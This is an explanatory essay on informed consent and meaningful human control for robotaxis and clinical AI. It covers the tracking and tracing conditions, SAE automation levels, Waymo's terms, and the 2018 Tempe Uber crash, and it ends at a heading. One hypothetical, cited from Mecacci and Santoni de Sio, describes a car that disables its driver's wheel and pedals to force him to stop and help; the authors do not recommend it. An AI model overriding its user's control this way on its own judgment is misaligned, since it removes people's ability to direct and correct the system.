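# Informed consent and meaningful human control in robotaxis and clinical AI

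## Who is affected, and what consent and control mean

Robotaxis and clinical AI make or shape decisions that could hurt people, usually without anyone having asked those people for permission. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi needs the car to detect her and brake. When software scores a hospital patient's record, a low score may lead a nurse to check on somebody else first, so the patient needs the score to be right, though she may not know it exists.

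Robotaxis are driverless cars that paying customers summon. They run commercially in several American and Chinese cities. Waymo, the American market leader, provides over 400,000 trips a week, according to Smith and Wansley's 2026 law review article *Regulating Robotaxis*. Clinical AI is a looser category, which includes software for reading scans, monitoring patients under anaesthesia, checking prescriptions and predicting who will fall ill.

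Debate about robotaxis and clinical AI centres on consent and control. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told what matters to the decision and understanding it. A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the reasons of the people concerned (the tracking condition) and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

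### What informed consent requires

Consent is informed only if it meets five conditions. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand and decide. Someone must tell her the purpose, the main risks and the alternatives. She must understand what she is told and choose voluntarily, without coercion or deceit. And she must give permission, by word, signature or another recognised act. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper, argues that competence and voluntariness are not enough if the person does not grasp what she is authorising. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use a longer list, which encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* reproduces. It adds a professional's recommendation and separates the patient's decision from her authorisation of the plan.

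The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, revised in 2025, describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. American and English courts have largely moved away from the professional standard. Ensuring that people understand the information is harder than disclosing it. People who join drug trials often don't realize that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. Some philosophers think such consent is still valid if the researchers gave participants a fair opportunity to understand, while others disagree.

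The requirement for informed consent comes from medical law and the ethics of research on people. Under medical law, a doctor who operates without permission may commit battery, and a doctor who fails to warn of a serious risk may be negligent. In research ethics, the Nuremberg Code, written after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential".

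The two roots of informed consent, battery law and research rules, both fit the pedestrian and the scored patient poorly. Battery involves touching, and software that reads a patient's record doesn't touch the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a testicular examination without consent, a serious wrong, with a doctor studying a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk, which may not violate informed consent. Scoring a record seems closer to studying the mole, at least until the score changes what happens to the patient's body. The research rules developed around people whom investigators recruit, and no one recruits the pedestrians who encounter a robotaxi.

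### Other things that pass for permission

Express consent is given explicitly, as when a patient signs a surgical form. Tacit consent is silence or conduct that people conventionally take as agreement, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object. Hypothetical consent is a claim about what someone would have agreed to, when they haven't actually agreed. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim.

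Writers on medicine often use the phrase "presumed consent", which is ambiguous. It can mean that an unconscious patient has silently agreed, which is a fiction, as critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have complained. It can also mean only that she would probably agree if she could, which may well be true but is a prediction about her rather than something she did.

Notice informs people without seeking their agreement, as when a shop puts up a sign about its cameras. An opt-out includes everyone who does not refuse. Some hospitals, for example, test all incoming patients for HIV except those who ask them not to. Defenders say this respects patients as long as refusing stays easy, which presumably also requires that patients know about the test. Collective authorisation is permission that a public body gives on behalf of everyone exposed to a risk. A legislature that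 sets a speed limit accepts some road deaths on behalf of all its citizens, including those who wanted a lower limit.

Silence or presence signals agreement only if the person could have refused without undue hardship, so a pedestrian does not tacitly consent to robotaxis merely by walking on a street where she knows they operate. David Hume made this point in 1748 against the theory that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. Compost Collective's *Health Care Ethics* (2025) summarizes a similar argument about medical consent by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that a patient without meaningful alternatives has not made a truly autonomous choice.

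In parts of the cities where Waymo operates, people could avoid its cars only by avoiding the streets. Smith and Wansley report that a Waymo carrying one of them could not change lanes because another Waymo beside it did not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind. Walking to work through that traffic does not show that a person consents to the cars, because she needs to get to work either way.

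One could object that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. That's true, and it seems to show that tacit consent was never what justified ordinary traffic. Licensing and traffic law did that job, and both are forms of collective authorisation. (Supporters of robotaxis have a different reply, that a car which lowers the risk needs no permission.)

### Users, people served, and bystanders

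The user of a system operates it or calls on it, the person served is the one it is meant to benefit, and a bystander is exposed to it without being either. In a robotaxi, the rider is both user and person served, and the bystanders are pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other cars. In a hospital, the clinician is the user and the patient is the person served. This matters for consent because the person who chose the tool and can question its output is not the person whose health depends on it. Hospitals arguably have bystanders too, such as a patient who waits longer because the software gave someone else a higher score.

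Of all these people, only the rider accepts terms. Waymo's terms of service (Waymo, 2023) bind anyone who clicks to accept them or uses the service, including a guest on a ride somebody else ordered. The company warns that its cars depend on emerging technologies and "may function erratically or improperly, with little to no advance notice". In the same section, the rider acknowledges that she understands the risks, which are oddly mild: she may not reach her destination, or may experience inconvenience or discomfort. The section does not mention collisions or injuries.

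A Waymo rider gives up less than the heading "Assumption of Risk" suggests. Waymo caps its liability at the price of the ride, but the cap does not apply to personal injury to the extent that the company's negligence or a defect in its service caused it. The rider mostly gives up the right to go to court. Apart from small claims and a few other exceptions, disputes go to confidential individual arbitration, without a jury or a class action, unless she emails an opt-out within thirty days of first accepting the terms. Arbitration clauses are common in the industry; Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* (which cover other companies' autonomous vehicles) and Avride's *Terms of Service* all have one.

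Robotaxi riders give express permission, but informed consent also requires disclosure and understanding, and riders are told little and no one checks whether they understand it. Their consent is fairly voluntary, since most could take another taxi.

A rider's consent does nothing for anyone outside the car, because consent is permission for something to be done to oneself, and a person can't give it for a stranger. A proxy can sometimes consent for someone else, and Waymo's rules let minors come along as guests if a parent or guardian agrees, but no rider is a proxy for the cyclist in the next lane. The same limit applies in contract law. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026), an article by a claimants' lawyer for other lawyers, sorts injured people by their relation to the contract. Account holders must arbitrate. Whether guests must do so depends on facts such as whether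 they had a chance to read the terms, had ridden before or were minors. Pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other vehicles are not bound by the contract and can sue in court, provided they have no Waymo account.

Waymo's arbitration clause covers all disputes relating to its services. If a Waymo hit a pedestrian who had once opened an account to try a ride, she might have to argue that the clause did not cover her injury. If the clause did apply, terms she accepted to take a ride would bind her in a dispute over an injury she suffered as a pedestrian.

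Robotaxis also collect data on people outside the car. According to Waymo's privacy policy (2026), its vehicles sense their surroundings with external cameras, lidar, radar and microphones. The microphones are used to detect sirens, and the company says it has safeguards to limit the capture of human voices. But the first choices the policy offers, such as deleting an account or changing a phone's location settings, don't help a passer-by who has never installed the app.

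### How a robotaxi drives, and who can step in

A robotaxi's automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to perform the whole driving task while it is engaged. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect her. Perception software identifies her as a person, and prediction software estimates where she will be next. Planning software then chooses an action, such as waiting, and a path and speed, which a control module turns into braking and steering. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) groups these steps into three stages: sense, plan and act. Some companies use a single machine learning model instead of separate modules.

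A robotaxi's driving system works only within its operational design domain, the places, roads and weather it was designed for. Every car in a fleet runs more or less the same software, so in a sense, as Smith and Wansley observe, all of one company's robotaxis have the same driver. A fault that endangers a pedestrian in one car is therefore likely to be present in the others.

Engineers describe the division of labour between human and machine with the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and that SAE is now updating. The levels that matter here are these:

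| Level | Who drives | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, while the car steers and controls its speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | Nothing; the system must reach a safe stop by itself if something fails |

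Robotaxis that carry passengers with an empty driver's seat are Level 4. During the 2010s, companies testing such systems on public roads kept a safety operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over when the automation failed. Near the end of the decade, some began testing without one. A safety operator nominally has complete control, since she can brake at any moment, but whether she can brake in time depends on what she is watching and how much warning she gets.

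When the driver's seat is empty, people can help the vehicle remotely in two ways that are easy to confuse. Under the SAE standard, remote assistance means that a person sends information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means that the person performs some or all of the driving in real time. Shi and colleagues propose a clearer test, based on where the human input enters the vehicle's processing. If it enters at the sense or plan stage, the vehicle is still driving and the human is assisting. If it goes straight to the act stage, to the controllers or actuators, the human is driving.

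The equipment a remote worker uses does not determine whether the work counts as remote assistance. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped for what may be only a shadow on the road. A remote worker with a steering wheel and pedals steers straight over it. This is still remote assistance, because the car treats the steering as an answer to its question ("it's safe to drive there") and does not copy the movement.

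The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance determines who is driving, but assistance can still be dangerous. A remote assistant who tells the car that an area is drivable may cause it to disregard an object it had detected and move where it can no longer reliably avoid collisions. Shi and colleagues hold that somebody must keep monitoring the vehicle in such cases. Assistance is also not rare. Smith and Wansley cite reports from late 2023 that Cruise's robotaxis needed it every four to five miles. They add that Baidu uses remote driving on freeways in China as needed.

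### Clinical software that advises and clinical software that decides

Medicine has a similar line between systems that inform a decision and systems that make it. In anaesthesia, a depth-of-anaesthesia monitor estimates how deeply a patient is under, and the anaesthetist uses the reading to set the dose. The monitor is a form of clinical decision support, which gives a clinician a score, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to her. A closed-loop system, which so far exists only in experiments, takes the same kind of reading and sets the dose itself.

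In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues base their account of consent on whether software advises or decides. They work from Swiss law but expect their conclusions to apply in much of Europe. They think a doctor usually has no more duty to mention software that advises than to mention other tools, and that the patient's implicit consent is enough. If the software decides, they think the doctor must tell the patient and allow them to refuse, because the patient would not expect a machine to take over a judgment that doctors and patients have traditionally made together. They treat the transfer of patient data to an outside company as a separate matter, which may require disclosure or consent under data protection law whether the software advises or decides.

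Shaw and colleagues' examples show that the need for explicit consent does not depend only on who signs the order. In one, software examines a normal electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and predicts that the patient will later develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A physician still prescribes the anticoagulant, a drug that raises the risk of bleeding and that the patient may take for life. But the physician has never seen the abnormal rhythm and cannot verify the prediction, so Shaw and colleagues require explicit consent. This seems right, and it implies a stricter test than the one they state. Under that test, the software's output counts as advice only if the clinician has some independent means of disagreeing with it.

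Implicit consent is the weaker part of the account. It is a form of tacit consent, so it requires patients to know there is something to object to, and Shaw and colleagues themselves write that many patients are unaware of the growing use of AI in their care. They compare implicit consent to AI with the consent to technology that patients give on entering a hospital, such as for a CT scan. But software that works through a patient's record in the background is invisible to her, unlike a CT scanner, which she can hardly miss.

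## Meaningful human control: two conditions and how to test them

People who cannot refuse a robotaxi or a risk score depend on somebody else to keep it under control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Critics argued that such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants well enough to obey the laws of war, and that a machine should never decide whether a person lives. They also feared that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. The campaign group Article 36 turned these worries into the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

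Many scholars and diplomats accepted the principle of meaningful human control, but engineers and commanders could do little with it because nobody had said in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define those requirements in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Both philosophers worked at Delft University of Technology, and the driving studies that later tested their account also came from Delft, which is a reason to want independent checks.

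They start by observing that a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. She may press a button whenever a light goes on, without the information or options to do otherwise. Or she may have real influence but misjudge what the machine can do. A law could still make her liable, but they think this would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a person has "guidance control", which means that the process leading to her action responds to reasons and is her own. They do not ask whether people have a free will that escapes causation.

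An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside but cannot leave the house fails the first condition. He recognises the reason to help, but his phobia stops him from acting on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, since she acts on somebody else's reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the result, because she chose a method she knew to be random.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main idea is to treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. When a company deploys a driverless car, the car's software is part of the mechanism that has to respond to reasons, and somebody has to own that mechanism. On this view, delegating a decision to a machine does not by itself end human responsibility for it.

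### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. It was not tracking wolves, because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robotaxi's safety record might similarly depend on something that usually accompanies pedestrians,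 such as a marked crossing, and the car might do worse where that is missing.

A system has to track the relevant facts as well as the relevant people's reasons, and whether it tracks the facts can depend on what its users know. A fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent too much tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Under this account, a system does not have to respond perfectly. People have to set a threshold of responsiveness for each use, and a robot in health care should probably respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Changing the surroundings can also help. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it runs in a separate lane.

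A system can meet the tracking condition without being good. Suppose a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it suits her strategy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think her attack meets both of their conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. Meaningful human control therefore cannot replace consent, because a system could meet both conditions even if everyone exposed to it objected.

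### The tracing condition

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame her for those effects, given her role.

The idea extends a familiar point about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to when she decided to drink, knowing she would drive. With complex machines, responsibility often traces back to other people. A pilot should check that her aircraft will let her do what she ought to, but she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's checks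 feasible.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody satisfies the condition, because each group has only one kind of understanding. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

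The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem of responsibility gaps in 2004. He argued that blame requires some ability to predict and control what happens, which machine learning can take away. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or that they are new. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, think they do exist and adopt a classification with four kinds:

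- a gap in culpability, when nobody is blameworthy
- a gap in moral accountability, when the people involved can't understand or explain what the system did
- a gap in public accountability, when officials can't explain it to those they answer to
- a gap in active responsibility, when people can't meet their obligations to prevent harm in the first place

A law that makes the manufacturer pay for every crash would compensate victims but leave most of these gaps open, because paying does not require anyone to understand the crash.

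### A car with two modes

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to a car that lets a person switch between manual and automated driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They begin with a model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into planning a trip, carrying out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operating the steering and pedals. They object that this model could count a driver as in control when she has only a general plan and does not understand how the car carries it out. The model also considers only the driver.

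Their alternative ranks reasons by how closely they influence the car's behaviour. An intention, such as steering right, is the closest. The plan that explains it, such as leaving the motorway to get home, is further away. A society's norms, including traffic law, are furthest away and constrain everybody's plans. More distant reasons usually lie further back in time and are more complex, but only the order matters. Someone on Earth who steers a rover around a crater on Mars has a very close reason in this sense, although the rover responds about fourteen minutes later.

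In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver's job was to watch the road and correct the car. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it responded to his closest reasons, as any ordinary car would. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it had no system that would detect that he was not going to intervene and slow the car to a stop in the emergency lane.

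Being able to steer and brake a car is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control. A driver can have that ability while the car fails to serve what she most wants. A train passenger, meanwhile, carries out her plan to get somewhere without steering anything. Likewise, a driverless car could respond to its passenger's plan, its designers' intentions and the law with nobody at the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can increase human control.

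They also sketch a policy that a car might follow when reasons conflict. The car responds to the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their first story, Lucy insists on driving home manually through fog, and the car lets her until it swerves around a wreck she has not seen. In the second, John is using the autopilot when he reaches the same wreck and would rather not stop. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on a safety vest and help.

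John has lost all operational control, but his car still tracks human reasons, namely those behind a legal duty of rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend such a car. They say reasonable people may disagree on the normative question of which reasons should take priority. The example shows how people outside a vehicle can have a claim on it. The crash victims never dealt with John or his car's manufacturer, and the car stops for them only because lawmakers imposed a duty and engineers built it in. A robotaxi would have to be made to respond to a pedestrian's interests in much the same way.

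Mecacci and Santoni de Sio respond to the objection that no car can recognise human reasons and the conflicts between them. They argue that the "system" includes people, roads and laws as well as the car, and that designers can build in responses to reasons the car does not understand. This seems right for conflicts that somebody foresaw, but it is less reassuring about the rest.

### Four properties for designers

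The two conditions are abstract. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) use them to derive four properties that designers can work towards, and illustrate the properties with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

First, the system needs an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the AI has to stay inside it. An ordinary operational design domain covers where a system can work, and the moral version adds where it ought to work. For instance, a hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use of it.

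Second, the humans and the AI need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. If a driver thinks the car is in charge while its software leaves control to the driver, neither is controlling the car. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software need to use the same definition of "competence".

The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who may take over at any time has full authority, but if the car warns her only at the last second, she lacks the ability to use it. A manager who signs off on the software's recommendations without assessing the applicants is in a similar position. A physician who prescribes an anticoagulant based on a software prediction she cannot check arguably is too, because she has the authority to refuse but little basis for knowing when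 she should.

Fourth, explicit links must connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who know they are morally responsible. This means recording the relevant decisions about design, use and policy so that others can inspect them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but argue that without such records nobody could check whether that condition is met.

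### Attempts to measure control

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an early scoring table for tracing. Assessors use a six-point scale to rate everyone involved on four aspects: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility. They take the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of these four scores is the final result.

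As described, this procedure can give top marks even when nobody meets the tracing condition. Suppose an engineer scores top marks for understanding the system but low marks for accepting responsibility, and a driver scores the reverse. If the other two aspects score well, the table gives top marks overall, because somebody does well on each aspect. But the tracing condition requires one person who does well on both kinds of understanding, and neither of them does. Taking the lower of each person's two scores, and then the highest of those results, would fix this.

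In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared drivers' sense of control with their behaviour. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited around Delft University of Technology, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. In each trial, they drove about 1.4 kilometres on a two-lane road with slower vehicles to overtake and oncoming traffic. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. In each of the eight automated trials, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

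Four of the eight trials used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. The other four used traded control, in which the driver took over completely by pushing hard enough, and the automation resumed after she eased off. After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle". Five corresponded to the second, third and fourth properties above, and the other two covered safety and trust.

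Drivers reacted faster under shared control and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. The reaction times are not strictly comparable, because George and colleagues defined the driver's first response differently in each mode. As the researchers had predicted, the more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. In written answers, drivers complained when the wheel resisted them and liked gentle guidance that matched what they wanted to do.

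In another result that went against the researchers' prediction, trials with slower reactions tended to get higher ratings for "sufficient control". The sample is small and the correlation could have several explanations, but it is a reason to be wary of using a driver's sense of control as evidence that she has it. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. They also studied only the driver's view, so no rating captured the reasons a real motorcyclist would have had for wanting the car to behave differently.

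*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Their answers fell into thirteen categories of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency and adapting to local customs.

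The specialists then considered a passenger heading to an important meeting whose car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty other lane. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may break a rule within limits when strict obedience would undermine something more important. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's simple policy would probably keep the car behind the cyclist, because a traffic law is a more distant reason than the passenger's hurry. Both proposals are meant to track human reasons, so the tracking condition alone does not settle even an ordinary overtaking decision. The study also did not ask cyclists what the car should do, although the cyclist bears most of the risk.

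Evidence about cars already on the road is less favourable to their makers. George and colleagues cite a crash-based evaluation that found that drivers of commercial systems often do not know how well the car, or they themselves, can react. Manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility. This closely resembles the split between programmers and commanders. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a focus group in which eleven Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy.

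### Objections

The framework has no rule for whose reasons should take priority when they conflict, and its use of "reason" is ambiguous. The word can mean what motivates somebody, such as a driver's wish to get home quickly, or what really counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suryana and colleagues choose the second meaning, following a distinction drawn by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. Under that meaning, a car that speeds because its reckless owner likes speed fails the tracking condition, though it would pass if tracking concerned motives. The commander's unlawful weapon seems to fail too, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said it was under control.

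The second reading is more attractive morally, but it can prevent tracking from helping to identify who in particular controls a car. Some moral theories hold that everyone has the same reasons, for example to bring about the least harm. A car that responded to those reasons would respond to everyone's equally.

Defenders of the framework can reply that control was only ever a necessary condition for acceptable behaviour, and that choosing between reasons is a job for politics. That is a fair answer, but it means that some legitimate authority must first decide how much a pedestrian's safety should count against a passenger's time, because the framework cannot settle this.

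People also disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. In the weapons debate, the scholars Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell held that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thought it was enough for commanders to follow proper NATO targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures would ensure it. Their broad notion is useful for driverless cars, which have no one at the wheel, but it is easy to misunderstand. A company could claim that its cars are under meaningful human control because they follow the law and its engineers' intentions, while the public takes the claim to mean that somebody can stop the cars.

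Finally, a company might try to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a scapegoat. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person blamed for something they could not control. The safety operator in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is an obvious candidate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame.

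But the formal tracing condition covers only what a person understands. An operator who had studied the car's defects and signed a statement accepting responsibility could meet it even if she had no time to brake. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property closes this loophole by limiting her responsibility to what she has the authority and ability to do.

### Four questions for any system

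The two conditions and the objections to them suggest four questions to ask about a robotaxi or a clinical system:

1. **Whose reasons does it respond to?** The answer should cover bystanders and patients as well as users and owners, and say who decided which reasons take priority.
2. **Who can change its behaviour in time?** This person needs the authority to intervene, a working means of doing so, and enough warning to use it. For a car that may be a second or two, and for a risk score it may be hours.
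3. **What does that person know?** She needs to know what the system can and cannot do, what is happening now, and what would show that the system is wrong.
4. **Who answers for harm?** Someone must be able to explain what happened, and anyone who takes the blame must have had a real chance to prevent it.

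## Tempe, 2018: whether bystanders were research subjects

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had equipped with an experimental automated driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test there or to consult the people who used the street.

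The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but does not assign legal fault. Its investigators had the car's sensor data and camera recordings, and the operator's phone records.

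### What the car detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 mph. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
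| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Travelling along the next lane, or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

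The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its type. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. But each time the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore predicted that Herzberg would stay still or travel along the lane beside the car's, although she had been crossing towards the car's lane all along. The system assigned no goal to objects it classified as unknown and treated them as stationary.

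Even a correct classification might not have saved her. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently as a pedestrian. It relied on marked crossings much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wolf classifier relied on snow.

Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for them. The company had prepared its employees for a hazard that it had not prepared its software for. At the crash site, a brick pattern on the central reservation even looked like a footpath, although signs told people to use the crosswalk, which was 380 feet away. (The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.)

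### Why the car did not brake

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened, then by design held off braking for one second. Uber was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. So the system waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking that was harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity) or too abrupt. During that time it could check the hazard, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began.

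If the danger remained after that second, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. By then no permitted braking could have prevented the collision with Herzberg, so the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

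Besides the one-second delay, Uber also limited how abruptly the brakes could come on. By a rough calculation, braking at the maximum permitted force from the moment the system recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the brakes had reached that force at once. With the limit, the car would still have been doing about 35 mph, even without the delay.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed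 that the sensors worked ideally. However, the British firm Thatcham Research drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### What the operator was doing

The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show for the whole trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, the final time from about six seconds until one second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators log events, but its records contain no such activity.

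According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had the authority to stop the car, but she was not paying attention, and Uber had done little to help her stay attentive.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this lapse "automation complacency" and notes that it gets worse as the machine gets more reliable. The Tempe operator had already completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then moved to a single operator, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

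Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, since tests had found methamphetamine in her blood.

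Prosecutors charged only the operator, not Uber. She faced a charge of negligent homicide and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment, according to Millar and Heppner's *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (2023). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

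Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now had two operators, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own system no longer delayed braking. Uber's simulations indicated that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. In December 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer.

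### The case for calling it research

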